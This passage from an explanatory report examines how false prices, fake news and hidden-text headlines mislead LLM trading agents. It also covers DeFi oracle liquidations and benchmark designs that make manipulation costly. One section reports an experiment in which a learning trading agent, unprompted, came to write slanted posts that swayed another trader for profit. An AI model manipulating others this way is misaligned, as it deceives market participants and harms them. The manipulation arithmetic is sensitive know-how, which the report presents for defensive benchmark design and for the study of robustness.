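| False signals aimed at common trading rules | 55.2 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 32.7 |

Seven models, including Grok, scored between 32 and about 34 at every level. Yuan and colleagues think these models either hardly traded or bought and held. Such an agent is safe from false prices only because it ignores prices, but it also doesn't pass the error on. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 traded actively and scored about the same at every level.

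Only Gemma's and GPT-4o's scores changed much. Strangely, Gemma's score fell 28 points with random noise but only 7.5 with false signals designed to mislead traders, and GPT-4o did better with the false signals. Each model ran only once, on six crypto tasks, so much of this could be luck. The score measures profit, so it doesn't reveal whether a model noticed that anything was wrong with the prices.

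In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced an agent's data tools with ones that showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, each about 60% below its earlier price. The agent treated this as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the tools showed prices near their old levels, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it acted as if it still owned the Apple shares and did nothing.

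A person would probably have checked whether Microsoft had really lost 61% of its value. The mistake could have cost more in a live market, where an order without a price limit buys at the true price. At the second day's prices, the agent's $1,900 purchase would have cost about $4,900, more cash than it had.

An agent's record of its own holdings is also a feed, and errors in it can be worse. Yan and colleagues altered one agent's records so that its holding appeared unchanged after each sale. The agent kept selling shares it no longer had, built up a large bet on falling prices, and lost 61% of its money in a month.

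### Text as a price feed

Many agents also trade on news and social media posts. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and the last five minutes of prices. In half the cases, they also included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounts. When given the report, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case. They nearly always sold the whole holding.

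The models differed more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen by 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold too, but it often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares.

Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
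|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of them it answered that the item needed confirmation, as a careful person would. Gemini's caution was less useful because it depended on the tweet's wording. When the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, as the original had, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions and often identified the hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini seems to have memorized the event without becoming more cautious about similar claims.

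The models could only answer buy, sell or hold and couldn't look for a second source, so an agent with a search tool might do better. But if agents do react this way, a small number of them can move a thinly traded share. In the simulated market, the false accounting report caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in every run with 300. In a separate test, a large sell order started the fall, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3% when they decided every four minutes and to 35.9% when they decided every minute.

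Other tests give mixed evidence about what protects an agent. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), false news misled groups of agents 74% of the time when the agents debated as equals, but only 9% in one design with a hierarchy. *TradeTrap* reports that an agent that follows fixed steps resisted fake news better than one that chooses its own tools, but the evidence is thin. The fixed-step agent earned 5.83% with fake news, with no matching run on genuine news for comparison. In other tests, it earned only about 1% without any attack.

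Some false inputs would mislead software but not a person. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment that altered headlines on a single day by adding hidden text and replacing letters with others that look the same to people but not to a computer. These changes lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by as much as 17.7.

#### The tariff headline of April 2025

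A false headline could have misled both people and software on 7 April 2025, when share prices were falling because of new US tariffs. Posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The claim apparently began when one person misinterpreted an interview, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025).

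Michigan Public (2025) traced how the claim spread. An X account called "Walter Bloomberg", which has more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated it. The television channel CNBC reported it, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. The White House denied the report, CNBC corrected it on air within about 20 minutes, and Reuters withdrew its story, according to PolitiFact.

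Newser's *How an Errant Headline Caused Markets to Surge*, citing NBC, reports that software that scans text for trading signals "likely picked up on the false claim". Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading. Neither article identifies the programs or states how much they bought, and people watching CNBC could also have bought in response to the claim.

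An agent that waited for a second source would have found CNBC and then Reuters, but both reports came from the same posts. Wang and Saxena's simulation suggests that such a failure matters, because the false headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs when the second-source check failed for half of 400 agents. A plausibility check would not have helped either, since Trump announced a very similar pause two days later.

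#### An agent that writes the posts

The false text can also come from another trading agent, as in the experiment mentioned earlier from *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*. Byrd gave a reinforcement-learning trader two outputs. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The other was a number from −1 to 1, which software turned into a phrase such as "extremely negative". A small language model took the phrase and wrote a post in that mood. About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of posts, judged whether they were positive or negative, and bought or sold accordingly.

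The learning trader's reward was the change in its portfolio's value. Nobody told it what the second number did, but it learned to set the mood of its posts so that the other trader's orders helped it. Byrd ran 180 sessions with posting and 180 without, using real Nasdaq orders for nine securities. The trader's average profit was $803 a day with posting and $533 without.

The source of the extra $270 is less clear. The trader that read the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before. The rest may have come from the replayed historical orders, which can't react to a changed price, or partly from luck, since results for most of the securities typically varied by around $2,000 between sessions. Byrd also tested the trader on the same hour of data it had trained on. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to use posts this way, but not how much it would earn in a real market.

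### The Pendle liquidations

On 25 August 2026, a 2.8% price move caused $36.1 million of forced loan repayments in 14 minutes. The move began on Pendle, a DeFi exchange that splits an interest-earning token into a principal token, which pays back the original value on a set date, and a yield token, which pays the interest until then. When traders bid up the yield token, the principal token falls in price.

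Borrowers on Morpho, a lending platform, had used principal tokens of reUSD, a token that earns interest in dollars, as collateral. Morpho's programs liquidated a loan when it exceeded 91.5% of the collateral's value. Many borrowers had bought principal tokens with borrowed money, deposited them and borrowed again. By repeating these steps, someone with $100 could build up $1,000 of collateral and $900 of debt. If the collateral's price then fell by 2.8%, the collateral would be worth $972 and the debt would equal 92.6% of that value, up from 90%, which would trigger liquidation.

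The loans were far larger than the market that priced their collateral. The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million* reports that borrowers in the main lending market owed $52.2 million, while the Pendle pool held about $9 million. Webacy's *Congratulations, Your Oracle Works. reUSD and Morpho Liquidations* (2026) reports that one wallet bought yield tokens in that pool, and that about $320,000 of trading was enough to set off the liquidations.

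The lenders lost nothing. The borrowers lost much less than $36 million because the liquidations also cancelled their debts. Liquidators repaid $36.1 million and took 38.6 million principal tokens, which should be worth about $1 each when they mature in December. The borrowers therefore lost at most about $2.5 million.

The price fell suddenly, and the feed correctly reported a 15-minute average of real trades, as its designers intended. But reUSD itself had not lost value. The interest rate implied by the pool's prices jumped from 11% to 20% without any change in reUSD's finances, so the price was a poor guide to what the collateral would pay in December. This counts as a distortion only if the feed was meant to measure the value of the collateral rather than the pool's price.

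Nobody has established whether the buyer meant to trigger the liquidations. One blockchain analyst concluded that the buyer and the main liquidator were the same party, because the liquidator had paid the buyer's transaction fees several times. The analyst put the profit at $360,000 or more. The company behind reUSD said it was investigating.

A price that was simply wrong had caused similar damage at Aave, another lending platform, five months earlier.

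| | Morpho, 25 August 2026 | Aave, 10 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the reported price | 2.8% | 2.85% |
| Cause | Purchases in a small pool | A faulty software update |
| Real trades at the lower price | Yes, in that pool | No |
| Liquidations | $36.1 million | About $26.6 million |

Aave's oracle capped the price of wstETH, a token similar to cbETH. An automated program called a Risk Agent updated the cap using a past exchange rate and a date that did not match it, which pushed the reported price below the true one, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) and The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). The resulting liquidations hit 34 accounts. Chaos Labs, which ran the oracle, accepted responsibility in its own *Post-Mortem*, and its founder promised to repay users in full.

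A person could have helped in both cases. The update took effect within one block without human review, according to Rekt's *Aave*. A reviewer might have noticed that the new ceiling was below the market price. In the Pendle case, a human lender might have waited, since reUSD was sound. But people hadn't reduced the danger either, although a user had warned on Morpho's forum eight days earlier that the market had $55.9 million in loans and only $7.3 million in available funds.

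Waiting can hurt lenders instead. In March 2026, a feed with a fixed price valued the token wstUSR at $1.13 while it traded at 63 cents, which left the lending platform Fluid with more than $10 million in unpaid loans.

### AI inside the number

AI already helps to produce prices, though there is little public evidence of a language model setting a major benchmark on its own. MarketAxess, a bond trading platform, uses machine learning to estimate prices for bonds, including many that rarely trade. Moonwell's developers used a language model to help write price-feed code, and an error in that code was the lending program's third oracle malfunction in six months, according to Protos. The Aave program also changed a price without human approval, but its name is not evidence that it used a language model. A program that follows fixed rules can easily combine a rate with the wrong date.

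In trials, language models have also extracted data for oracles. In 2024 Chainlink ran a pilot with financial firms including Euroclear and Swift, in which several models read announcements of corporate actions, such as dividends and mergers. Mistakes in this kind of data can distort an index. If a company with a 5% weight splits each share into two and the administrator's data omits the split, the halved share price is counted as a loss and the index comes out 2.5% too low.

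Using language models to settle prediction markets, where people bet on future events, is mainly a research proposal. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that contracts in these markets pay out on an outcome that someone outside the market has to verify. If a yes-or-no outcome is judged wrongly, the whole payment goes to the wrong side, whereas a small error in an oil benchmark changes only a small part of a contract's value.

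Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of questions. If half of each model's errors come from something that misleads all three, such as the same false article, the vote is wrong on about 5.8%, and adding more models can't bring that below 5%. The overlap may be larger in practice. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

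Models can also disagree about the same evidence. When Yuan and colleagues had three models grade identical answers to financial research tasks, the average scores ranged from 49.4 to 78.2 out of 100. Scores calculated from trading results varied by only 0.3 points. Grading an answer is different from assessing a price, but the result suggests that an administrator could shift a benchmark by replacing one model with another.

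#### When one model's estimate becomes another's input

Errors are harder to notice when models use one another's estimates. Suppose two pricing models publish estimates for a rarely traded bond worth $100. Each gives half its weight to its own evidence and half to the other's latest estimate. The second model's evidence points to $100, but the first misreads a document, so its evidence points to $97. The two estimates settle at $98 and $99, so they differ by only $1 even though the evidence differs by $3.

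Their average is $98.50, the same as if neither model had used the other's estimate, but the gap between them has shrunk from $3 to $1. If each model put 90% of its weight on the other's estimate, the estimates would be $98.42 and $98.58, and anyone who compared them to check for errors would see almost perfect agreement. Agents might then trade the bond near $98.50, and those trades would look like independent evidence that the estimates were right.

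This loop requires only that each model use the other's output as evidence, so it can occur even between dissimilar models. Accurate information can spread in the same way.

To find the error, an administrator would need to know which inputs came from trades and which came from other models. An operator can keep a useful record of a language model's work by saving the prompt, the documents it read, the model version and the answer. The model's written explanation is weaker evidence because it may not describe what produced the answer. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, studies that test trading agents on market data usually control what data is available on each date, but don't record which inputs each decision used or where they came from. The survey found only one system, NextFund, that logged the path from evidence to trade.

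## Benchmark designs that make distortion costly

The formula that turns trades into a benchmark can limit damage in advance by making attempts to distort the benchmark more expensive or less effective, whereas records of where a number came from help an administrator find an error after the damage is done.

In the oil example, the buyer holds N linked barrels, buys Q barrels in the calculation window and raises the price by L dollars with each one. If only a share p of the price move reaches the benchmark, the linked position gains pN × LQ/2 while the purchase still loses Q × LQ/2, so

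net gain = (L/2) × Q × (pN − Q).

The manipulator's best purchase is pN/2 barrels, for a net gain of Lp²N²/8. The gain depends on the square of the pass-through, p, because when p is lower, each barrel moves the benchmark less and the manipulator therefore buys fewer barrels. The table uses the earlier figures of 100,000 linked barrels and a price that rises one cent for every 1,000 barrels bought.

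| Pass-through | Best purchase without fees | Net gain without fees | Best net gain with a fee of 10 cents a barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 barrels | $12,500 | $8,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 barrels | $3,125 | $1,125 |
| 25% | 12,500 barrels | $781 | $31 |
| 20% | 10,000 barrels | $500 | $0 |

Halving pass-through cuts the gain to a quarter, and with the fee, no push is profitable when pass-through is 20% or less. But pass-through (p) and the linked position (N) appear in the formula only as a product, so a trader can offset a halved pass-through by doubling the linked position. Limiting linked positions therefore protects a benchmark in the same way as changing the benchmark's formula to lower pass-through.

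Low pass-through also has a drawback, because a benchmark that reflected only half of every price move would miss half of any genuine change in the value of oil. The ideal formula would ignore temporary pushes and fully reflect lasting changes, but the two can look alike while the window is open.

### One bad trade in three averages

Suppose ten traders each exchange one unit at $100, and a manipulator adds a trade at $110. The table compares the VWAP with a volume-weighted median, which is the middle price when each unit traded is counted once. The trimmed VWAP drops the highest-priced and lowest-priced quarters of the volume, then averages the rest.

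| Size of the trade at $110 | VWAP | Trimmed VWAP | Volume-weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | $101.67 | $100.00 | $100 |
| 9 units | $104.74 | $104.47 | $100 |
| 11 units | $105.24 | $105.48 | $110 |

The VWAP rises with every unit the manipulator adds. The median stays at $100 until the manipulator has traded more than everyone else combined, and then jumps to the manipulator's price. If the window contains only one trade, as in the YieldBlox attack, all three equal the price of that trade.

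### How much a large trade should count

Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, worked out the best weight for each trade when some traders may manipulate. Their administrator sees only prices and sizes. It multiplies each price X by a weight f(s) that depends on the size s of the trade, and adds up the results:

benchmark = f(s₁)X₁ + f(s₂)X₂ + … + f(sₙ)Xₙ.

The weights have to add up to one on average. The administrator wants to minimize the expected squared gap between the benchmark and the asset's true value.

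Each trader privately knows R, the trader's gain when the benchmark rises by a dollar. A manipulator who trades s units at a price z dollars away from the market moves the benchmark by f(s) × z dollars and so gains R × f(s) × z. The trade loses γ × s × z, where γ is the loss per unit for each dollar away from the market price. Manipulation is profitable if R × f(s) is greater than γ × s for some trade size.

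Duffie and Dworczak assume that small trades are as informative as large ones, so without manipulation every trade should count equally. With a manipulator in the market, equal weights would let a tiny trade move the benchmark as much as a huge one, at almost no cost. They cite a report that oil traders sold a small amount at a loss to lower a published price, then bought shiploads at that price. The best formula therefore gives small trades almost no weight and increases the weight with size. The weight levels off for large trades, because otherwise the traders with the most to gain would trade enormous amounts and dominate the result.

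The administrator can deter everyone only if no trader's R exceeds γ times the expected total trading volume. When γ is 1, this requires every trader's linked position to be no larger than the expected volume in the market that sets the benchmark. Shearer and colleagues' simulated manipulator broke this condition. According to SEBI's figures, Jane Street also broke it on 17 January 2024, when its option exposure exceeded that day's total turnover in the index's shares.

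Even where full deterrence is possible, it may not give the most accurate benchmark. To discourage the trader most tempted to manipulate it, the administrator has to give many honest small trades too little weight, which makes the benchmark noisier. Duffie and Dworczak calculated an example with ten traders and an average linked position four times the size of a normal trade.

| Weighting | Traders who manipulate | Average squared error |
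|---|---|---|
| Best curve | 28% | 0.142 |
| Proportional to size up to a cap | 24% | 0.149 |
| Proportional to size throughout (VWAP) | 7% | 0.190 |

Equal weights would give an error of 0.10 if there were no manipulation. The simple capped rule does nearly as well as the best curve. The VWAP deters far more traders but has the largest error.

Whether an administrator should accept a manipulation rate of 28% depends on who uses the benchmark. Squared error gives the same weight to an honest error and an equally large error caused by manipulation. Someone who settles a contract every day can expect honest errors to even out over a year, but a manipulator on the other side of those contracts pushes the benchmark in the same direction each time, so that user would be better off with the VWAP.

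Manipulators can also get around capped weights by splitting their trades. If a trade of ten units counts no more than a trade of five, splitting the ten units into two trades of five doubles their weight. Duffie and Dworczak prove that when the administrator can't detect or prevent this, the VWAP is the best formula of the kind they study. Trading programs routinely split large orders, so capped weights are useful only if the administrator can add up each trader's trades. That is rarely possible on a blockchain, where one person can use hundreds of accounts.

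The proof depends on strong assumptions: traders act separately, the size of the price push is fixed in advance, and the formula can't exclude trades with unusual prices, which rules out medians and trimming. The published version of *Robust Benchmark Design* relaxes the first assumption by identifying the one linear formula that resists a certain form of collusion.

### When a median is harder to move than a mean

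Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, allows medians. He judges a formula by the minimum cost of moving the benchmark by a given amount, assuming the manipulator knows the formula.

Suppose a benchmark combines prices from eleven markets, all at $100, and a manipulator wants to raise the benchmark by $1. In the first case, moving one market's price by x dollars costs x². In the second, moving one market's price by any amount costs 1. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest prices.

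| Formula | Cheapest cost when large moves cost more | Cheapest cost when every move costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11 (move all eleven by $1) | 1 (move one by $11) |
| Trimmed mean | 9 (move nine by $1) | 3 (move three by $7) |
| Median | 6 (move six by $1) | 6 (move six by $1) |

The mean is the hardest to move in the first case and the easiest in the second. Hernando-Veciana argues that conventional markets resemble the first case, since each further push costs more than the last. DeFi is closer to the second because flash loans make large moves cheap, but the manipulator has to pay for each transaction to land at the right moment. He argues that this is why conventional benchmarks tend to be means and oracles tend to be medians. That explanation is doubtful, since SOFR, the main dollar rate, is a median, and the 4 p.m. currency fix, which he counts as a mean, also takes medians. His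 result is more useful as advice on how to design a benchmark.

When moving a price carries both a fixed cost and a cost that grows with the size of the move, some trimming is often best. Suppose moving a price costs 12 plus the square of the move. By his formula, it is then best to drop a quarter of the prices at each end. To raise that benchmark by $1, a manipulator would have to spend 8 for each price in the sample, compared with 6.9 for the mean and 6.5 for the median. The calculation assumes that all honest prices are the same. He defends this assumption for DeFi by arguing that arbitrage programs keep prices close together.

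He also shows that a benchmark should weight prices in proportion to how hard they are to move. Suppose a benchmark uses two markets, the cost of moving a price rises with the square of the move, and any given move costs nine times as much in the deep market as in the shallow one. If moving the shallow market's price by $1 costs one unit, a manipulator can raise an equally weighted benchmark by $1 for 3.6 units, mostly by pushing the shallow market. With weights of 90% on the deep market and 10% on the shallow one, the cheapest way to do it costs 10 units.

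Hernando-Veciana considers only the cost of manipulation, not accuracy, and Duffie and Dworczak consider accuracy but not medians, so neither paper can establish which formula is best overall.

### Windows, venues and minimum volumes

An administrator can also change which trades enter the formula.

| Design | What it makes harder | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming extreme prices | Moving the result with a few odd trades | The benchmark may ignore the first trades that reflect real news |
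| A longer window | Brief pushes | Contracts settle partly on old prices, and hedging takes longer |
| A randomly timed window | Trading only in the seconds that count | Hedgers can't be sure of getting the benchmark price |
| Several venues | Pushing one small market | Hedgers have to trade in several places, and one faulty source can spoil the result |
| A minimum volume | Setting the benchmark with one tiny trade | There may be no fresh benchmark on quiet days |
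| A closing auction | Pushing a thin market just before the close | The result depends on a few minutes of orders |

Lengthening the averaging window helps less than its effect on short pushes suggests. A five-minute push in the price moves a half-hour average by about a sixth of its size and a two-hour average by about a 24th. But a manipulator can also keep buying for the full two hours. The longer window then protects the benchmark only because it includes more honest trading and gives other traders more time to notice the high price and sell.

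Random timing has a similar limit. It mainly makes the result of manipulation uncertain. If an administrator waits until trading has ended and then randomly picks five minutes of a half-hour window to calculate the benchmark, a five-minute push on the price has one chance in six of counting in full. The average distortion is no lower than if the whole half hour were used, and the benchmark is noisier for honest users.

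A minimum volume would have kept the YieldBlox attacker's $5 trade from setting the price. But if the rule had required 1,000 tokens, the attacker could have traded $106,700 worth between their own two accounts for little more than the fees, as long as nobody else sold at that price. A rule that counts independent traders is better, if the administrator can tell which traders are independent.

### SOFR, the currency fix and the bitcoin rate

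SOFR's volume-weighted median covers loans from several parts of the market, according to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data*, so a few unusual loans have almost no effect on it. In one part of that market, some lenders accept a low rate to obtain a particular security. To keep most of these loans out, the New York Fed used to exclude loans in that part below a set percentile rate, but the share it removed varied and fell to as little as 7%, according to the New York Fed's *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Modifications*. Since November 2024 it has removed a constant 20% of the volume in that part, starting with the lowest rates. If many loans share the cut-off rate, it removes the same proportion of each.

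The New York Fed also excludes loans between parts of the same company when it can identify them. Such loans are the cheapest way to invent a price, since the company pays itself. The exclusion was meant to make the data consistent, but it also helps keep invented prices out.

The Federal Reserve's *Production of Rates Based on Data for Repurchase Agreements* (2017) describes a plan for the New York Fed to publish each day's volume and the 1st, 25th, 75th and 99th percentile rates alongside the benchmark, which is a median. Outsiders could then see whether the median looks unusual given the spread of that day's rates. The New York Fed would correct an error only on the same day, and only if the correction changed the median by more than a basis point.

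The way contracts use SOFR is another strong defence against manipulation. Many loans charge interest based on an average of the daily rates, and the New York Fed's *IOSCO statement of compliance* (2026) covers the compounded averages it publishes for this purpose. One day's rate makes up about one 90th of a three-month average. In the LIBOR example, a one-basis-point rise on one morning was worth $250,000 on a $10 billion position. The same rise in one day's SOFR is worth about $2,800. A manipulator could push the rate up on all 90 days, but would have to pay to do so each day. The drawback of averaging is that honest borrowers don't know their interest bill until the period is nearly over.

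The 4 p.m. currency fix is more exposed to manipulation because a single day's value settles a contract. The reform widened the window from one minute to five, so to move the median, a manipulator now has to hold the price away from its normal level for about 150 seconds instead of 30. Banks that promise clients the fix rate now have to hedge over five minutes, and the rate can move against them in that time. The longer window also doesn't stop banks from sharing their clients' orders with each other, which made the original manipulation work.

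The CME CF Bitcoin Reference Rate combines several of these ideas. Its administrator pools trades from several exchanges between 3 and 4 p.m. London time and divides the hour into twelve five-minute parts. It takes the volume-weighted median of each part and averages the twelve medians, according to CF Benchmarks' *BRR suitability analysis*. The *Analysis of CME CF Bitcoin Reference Rate* adds that the twelve parts count equally, however much trading each contains.

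The rate gives equal weight to each of its twelve five-minute parts, so a trader who buys heavily enough to lift the price by 6% throughout one part raises the rate by only 0.5%. In a plain volume-weighted average price, the same purchase could count for much more, because heavy buying adds volume at the high price. The design is weaker when trading is thin. If a part contains only one trade, at a price 12% too high, that trade raises the rate by 1%, whatever its size.

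This protection also makes the rate slow to reflect real price changes, which can hurt honest users. If news at 3:50 p.m. halves the price of bitcoin, ten of the twelve medians still reflect the old price, so the rate falls by only about 8% and contracts settle at almost twice the market price. Sellers of those contracts may be about as badly off as if someone had manipulated the rate.

### India's closing auction

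India changed how it sets the closing price of some shares in August 2026, then revised part of the new design within months. The closing price had been the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of a share's last 30 minutes of trading. SEBI's *Introduction of Closing Auction Session (CAS) in the Equity Cash Segment* (2026) replaced this with an auction for shares that have futures and options. SEBI wanted to bring buyers and sellers together in one place and let index funds trade at the official close.

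Traders could enter orders from 3:20 p.m. From 3:25 they could no longer cancel or change market orders, which accept whatever price the auction produces. Order entry ended at a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30. The closing price was the one at which the most shares could change hands, and it had to lie within 3% of the volume-weighted average price from 3:00 to 3:15.

The random ending discourages last-second orders like those Athena's program sent. If the ending is equally likely to fall at any moment between 3:28 and 3:30, an order sent ten seconds before 3:30 has a one-in-twelve chance of arriving in time. To be certain of taking part, a manipulator has to act by 3:28, which usually gives others some time to respond.

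But SEBI also used the auction price to settle expiring derivatives, which made a small push to that price very valuable. Suppose an index stands at 50,000 and an option pays out above 50,100. If large orders in the auction raise the index by 0.4% to 50,200, an option that would have expired worthless pays 100 points. If settlement instead uses a half-hour VWAP and the same rise occurs only in the last five minutes, the settlement value rises by about 33 points and the option pays nothing.

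Before the closing auctions began, the industry body FIA warned that the two main exchanges might produce different closing prices, Business Standard reported in *FIA flags concerns over Sebi's closing auction plan, seeks changes*. It also doubted that traders would have enough time to manage expiring positions. After the launch, traders complained about differing index closes, volatile option prices and possible manipulation, according to Business Today (2026). SEBI (2026) announced a review on 3 September, one month after the auctions began.

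The timetable had made matters worse because derivatives traded until 3:40 p.m., so traders could buy and sell expiring options while the auction was still setting their final value. The Pioneer's *SEBI proposes changes to expiry-day settlement price methodology* (2026) reported that SEBI had found "hyperactivity" in these options. SEBI proposed to stop publishing a provisional index value during the auction but keep publishing provisional prices for each share. Most respondents pointed out that sophisticated trading desks could reconstruct the index, according to VCCircle's *SEBI to partly reverse derivative settlement rules after pushback* (2026), a Reuters story. They were clearly right, since a program needs only the share prices and the index weights to do this, and so only less well-equipped traders would have lost the information.

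SEBI's final rules take effect on 7 December 2026. Expiring contracts will settle on the VWAP from 3:00 to 3:30 p.m., and the auction from 3:30 to 3:40 will set only the closing prices of shares, according to IANS's *SEBI's revised closing-auction rules to reshape F&O trading from Dec 7* (2026). Expiring index derivatives will stop trading at 3:30, according to IANS's *SEBI revises closing auction timings, retains 30-minute VWAP for expiry-day settlement* (2026). Orders in the auction will have no effect on those contracts. SEBI also considered an average that included the auction trades, and may adopt one after at least a year.

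The separation creates a risk for hedgers. Someone who sells shares in the auction and holds an option that settles on the earlier average gets two different prices, and either one can be higher. Policy Circle's *SEBI closing auction exposes a derivatives settlement flaw* warned of this risk while supporting a review.

The new settlement price is a half-hour VWAP, as the old one was. That method was already in use in July 2024, when SEBI alleges that Jane Street pushed the prices of index shares near the close. A half-hour average makes such a push more expensive than an auction lasting a few minutes would, but it does not limit the size of the option positions that make the push worthwhile.

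### Limits on borrowing against thin collateral

In a lending program, the linked position is the amount an attacker can borrow, so the program can limit it directly. The limit should depend on how much money it takes to move the collateral's price.

The pool from the DeFi example has $1 million on its dollar side. With a collateral factor of 20%, an attacker who multiplies the price by m and borrows B dollars must post collateral worth B/(0.2m) at its true price. The attacker's profit is B minus the true value of the collateral and the loss from pushing up the price. The table shows the attacker's best result under different caps on total borrowing.

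| Cap on borrowing against the token | Attacker's best result if others restore the price | Attacker's best result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Loss | Almost $1 million |
| $5 million | $1.2 million | Almost $5 million |
| $10 million | $4.8 million | Almost $10 million |
| $50 million | $40 million | Almost $50 million |

A cap of about $2.9 million or less makes every attack of this kind unprofitable if other traders respond. If none do, the push costs little, and the cap only limits the savers' loss.

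With the earlier estimate of TONIC's liquidity, the same calculation would have capped Tectonic's loans against the token at about $2 million, instead of the $120.4 million the attacker borrowed. Honest users would hardly have noticed, because they had posted only $26,000 of TONIC as collateral. Such a cap would restrict honest users more if the token were popular and its owners wanted to borrow more than its market could support.

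If a program calculates the cap automatically, an attacker could add money to the pool to raise the cap, borrow, and then withdraw the money. Basing the cap on the pool's lowest liquidity over the past month would make this slower and more expensive. The cap also has to account for other lenders, because an attacker who distorts a price once can use it to borrow from every program that reads that price.

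Hernando-Veciana describes another approach, by Arora and colleagues, which limits how fast the collateral's value can rise. For example, a program might let the price it uses go up by at most 5% an hour. With a collateral factor of 20%, an attacker needs to raise that price more than fivefold, which would take about 33 hours instead of the 20 minutes the Tectonic attack took. Honest borrowers would have to wait about 15 hours for a genuine doubling in price to count in full. This rule doesn't stop an attacker who pushes the price down to force liquidations. The limit also has to be set correctly, as Aave's faulty price cap showed.

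### What the IOSCO principles require

IOSCO's 2013 principles don't prescribe a formula. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO Publishes Final Report On Use Of ESG Indices As Benchmarks* groups the principles under governance, benchmark quality, methodology, and accountability.

The principles on quality most closely match this section's arithmetic. Under them, an administrator should consider the size and liquidity of the underlying market, its size relative to the trading that refers to the benchmark, and whether a few firms dominate the market. In the oil formula, these correspond to L, N and the share of the window that one trader can control. A benchmark should also be "anchored" in real transactions or firm quotes, as Duffie and Dworczak put it, and the administrator should set out in advance which data it uses first and what it does when those data run out.

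Under other principles, the administrator should publish its method, briefly explain each result, consult before material changes and review the benchmark as its market changes. Such a review would have helped with LIBOR, because trading in its underlying market had nearly stopped long before the benchmark ended.

IOSCO's review of benchmarks based on environmental and social criteria, which A&O Shearman summarises, found that the principles apply broadly but need additions where data involve judgement and methods keep changing. Prices estimated by a language model would probably raise the same difficulty. The principles are recommendations, so they bind an administrator only where national law adopts them or a contract requires them, and many oracles are subject to no such law or contract.

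### Defences against an agent that learns the formula

A manipulator can learn exactly what to target from a benchmark's published method. Keeping the method secret would be a poor solution, because honest users couldn't check the benchmark or hedge against it. Secrecy would also do little to stop a learning agent, which only needs to find out which trades raised its reward.

Both theoretical papers assume a manipulator who knows the formula and responds optimally. An agent that learns well would act like that manipulator, so the papers' conclusions don't depend on human traders being slow. The effectiveness of a borrowing cap, or of a contract that averages 90 days of SOFR, doesn't depend on slow traders either, because both measures reduce what even a perfect manipulator can earn.

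Defences that rely on traders' habits are more fragile. The oil buyer in the basic model trades at an even pace, so only half of the final price rise enters a TWAP. If the buyer instead bought everything in the first minute and the price stayed up for the rest of the half hour, nearly the whole rise would enter the benchmark at the same cost. The best net gain would then be about $50,000 instead of $12,500. An agent could discover this by trying different timings.

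Fixed thresholds have a similar weakness. A 3% price band stops a wildly priced trade, but an agent can learn the limit and stay just inside it. An agent could also use trial and error on a private copy of the blockchain to find the gap in YieldBlox's check on sudden price changes. It can get around capped weights by splitting its orders, and around minimum volumes by trading with itself.

Randomness holds up better because an agent cannot learn from training when the next auction will close, although it can learn to place its orders before the random period starts. Randomly chosen windows also make the agent's rewards noisier, as high volatility did in the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues, so the agent needs more attempts to distinguish an effective push from a lucky one. A firm with an accurate simulator could still run the extra attempts cheaply.

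There is very little direct evidence on how well these designs work. India's auction is the nearest thing to a real-world test, but SEBI changed the timetable, the closing price and the settlement price at the same time, and the published evidence consists mostly of complaints and price swings. No one has shown that learning agents caused them. Shearer and colleagues tested their simulated manipulators against a VWAP. A useful next experiment would be to train a new manipulator in the same market against each of several formulas, such as a median, a capped VWAP and a randomly timed window, then measure how far each benchmark moved and how much worse it tracked the true value when nobody was manipulating it.

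## Detecting a distorted benchmark and tracing it to an AI agent

No benchmark formula prevents every distortion, so regulators also need ways to detect distortions afterward. Before they can act against an AI agent, they have to establish that the benchmark was wrong, identify whose trades moved it, and show that a model rather than a person chose those trades. Public prices help establish that the benchmark was wrong. Identifying the trader requires confidential records of orders and holdings, and the trading firm holds most of the evidence about whether a model or a person chose the trades.

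### Screens for a distorted number

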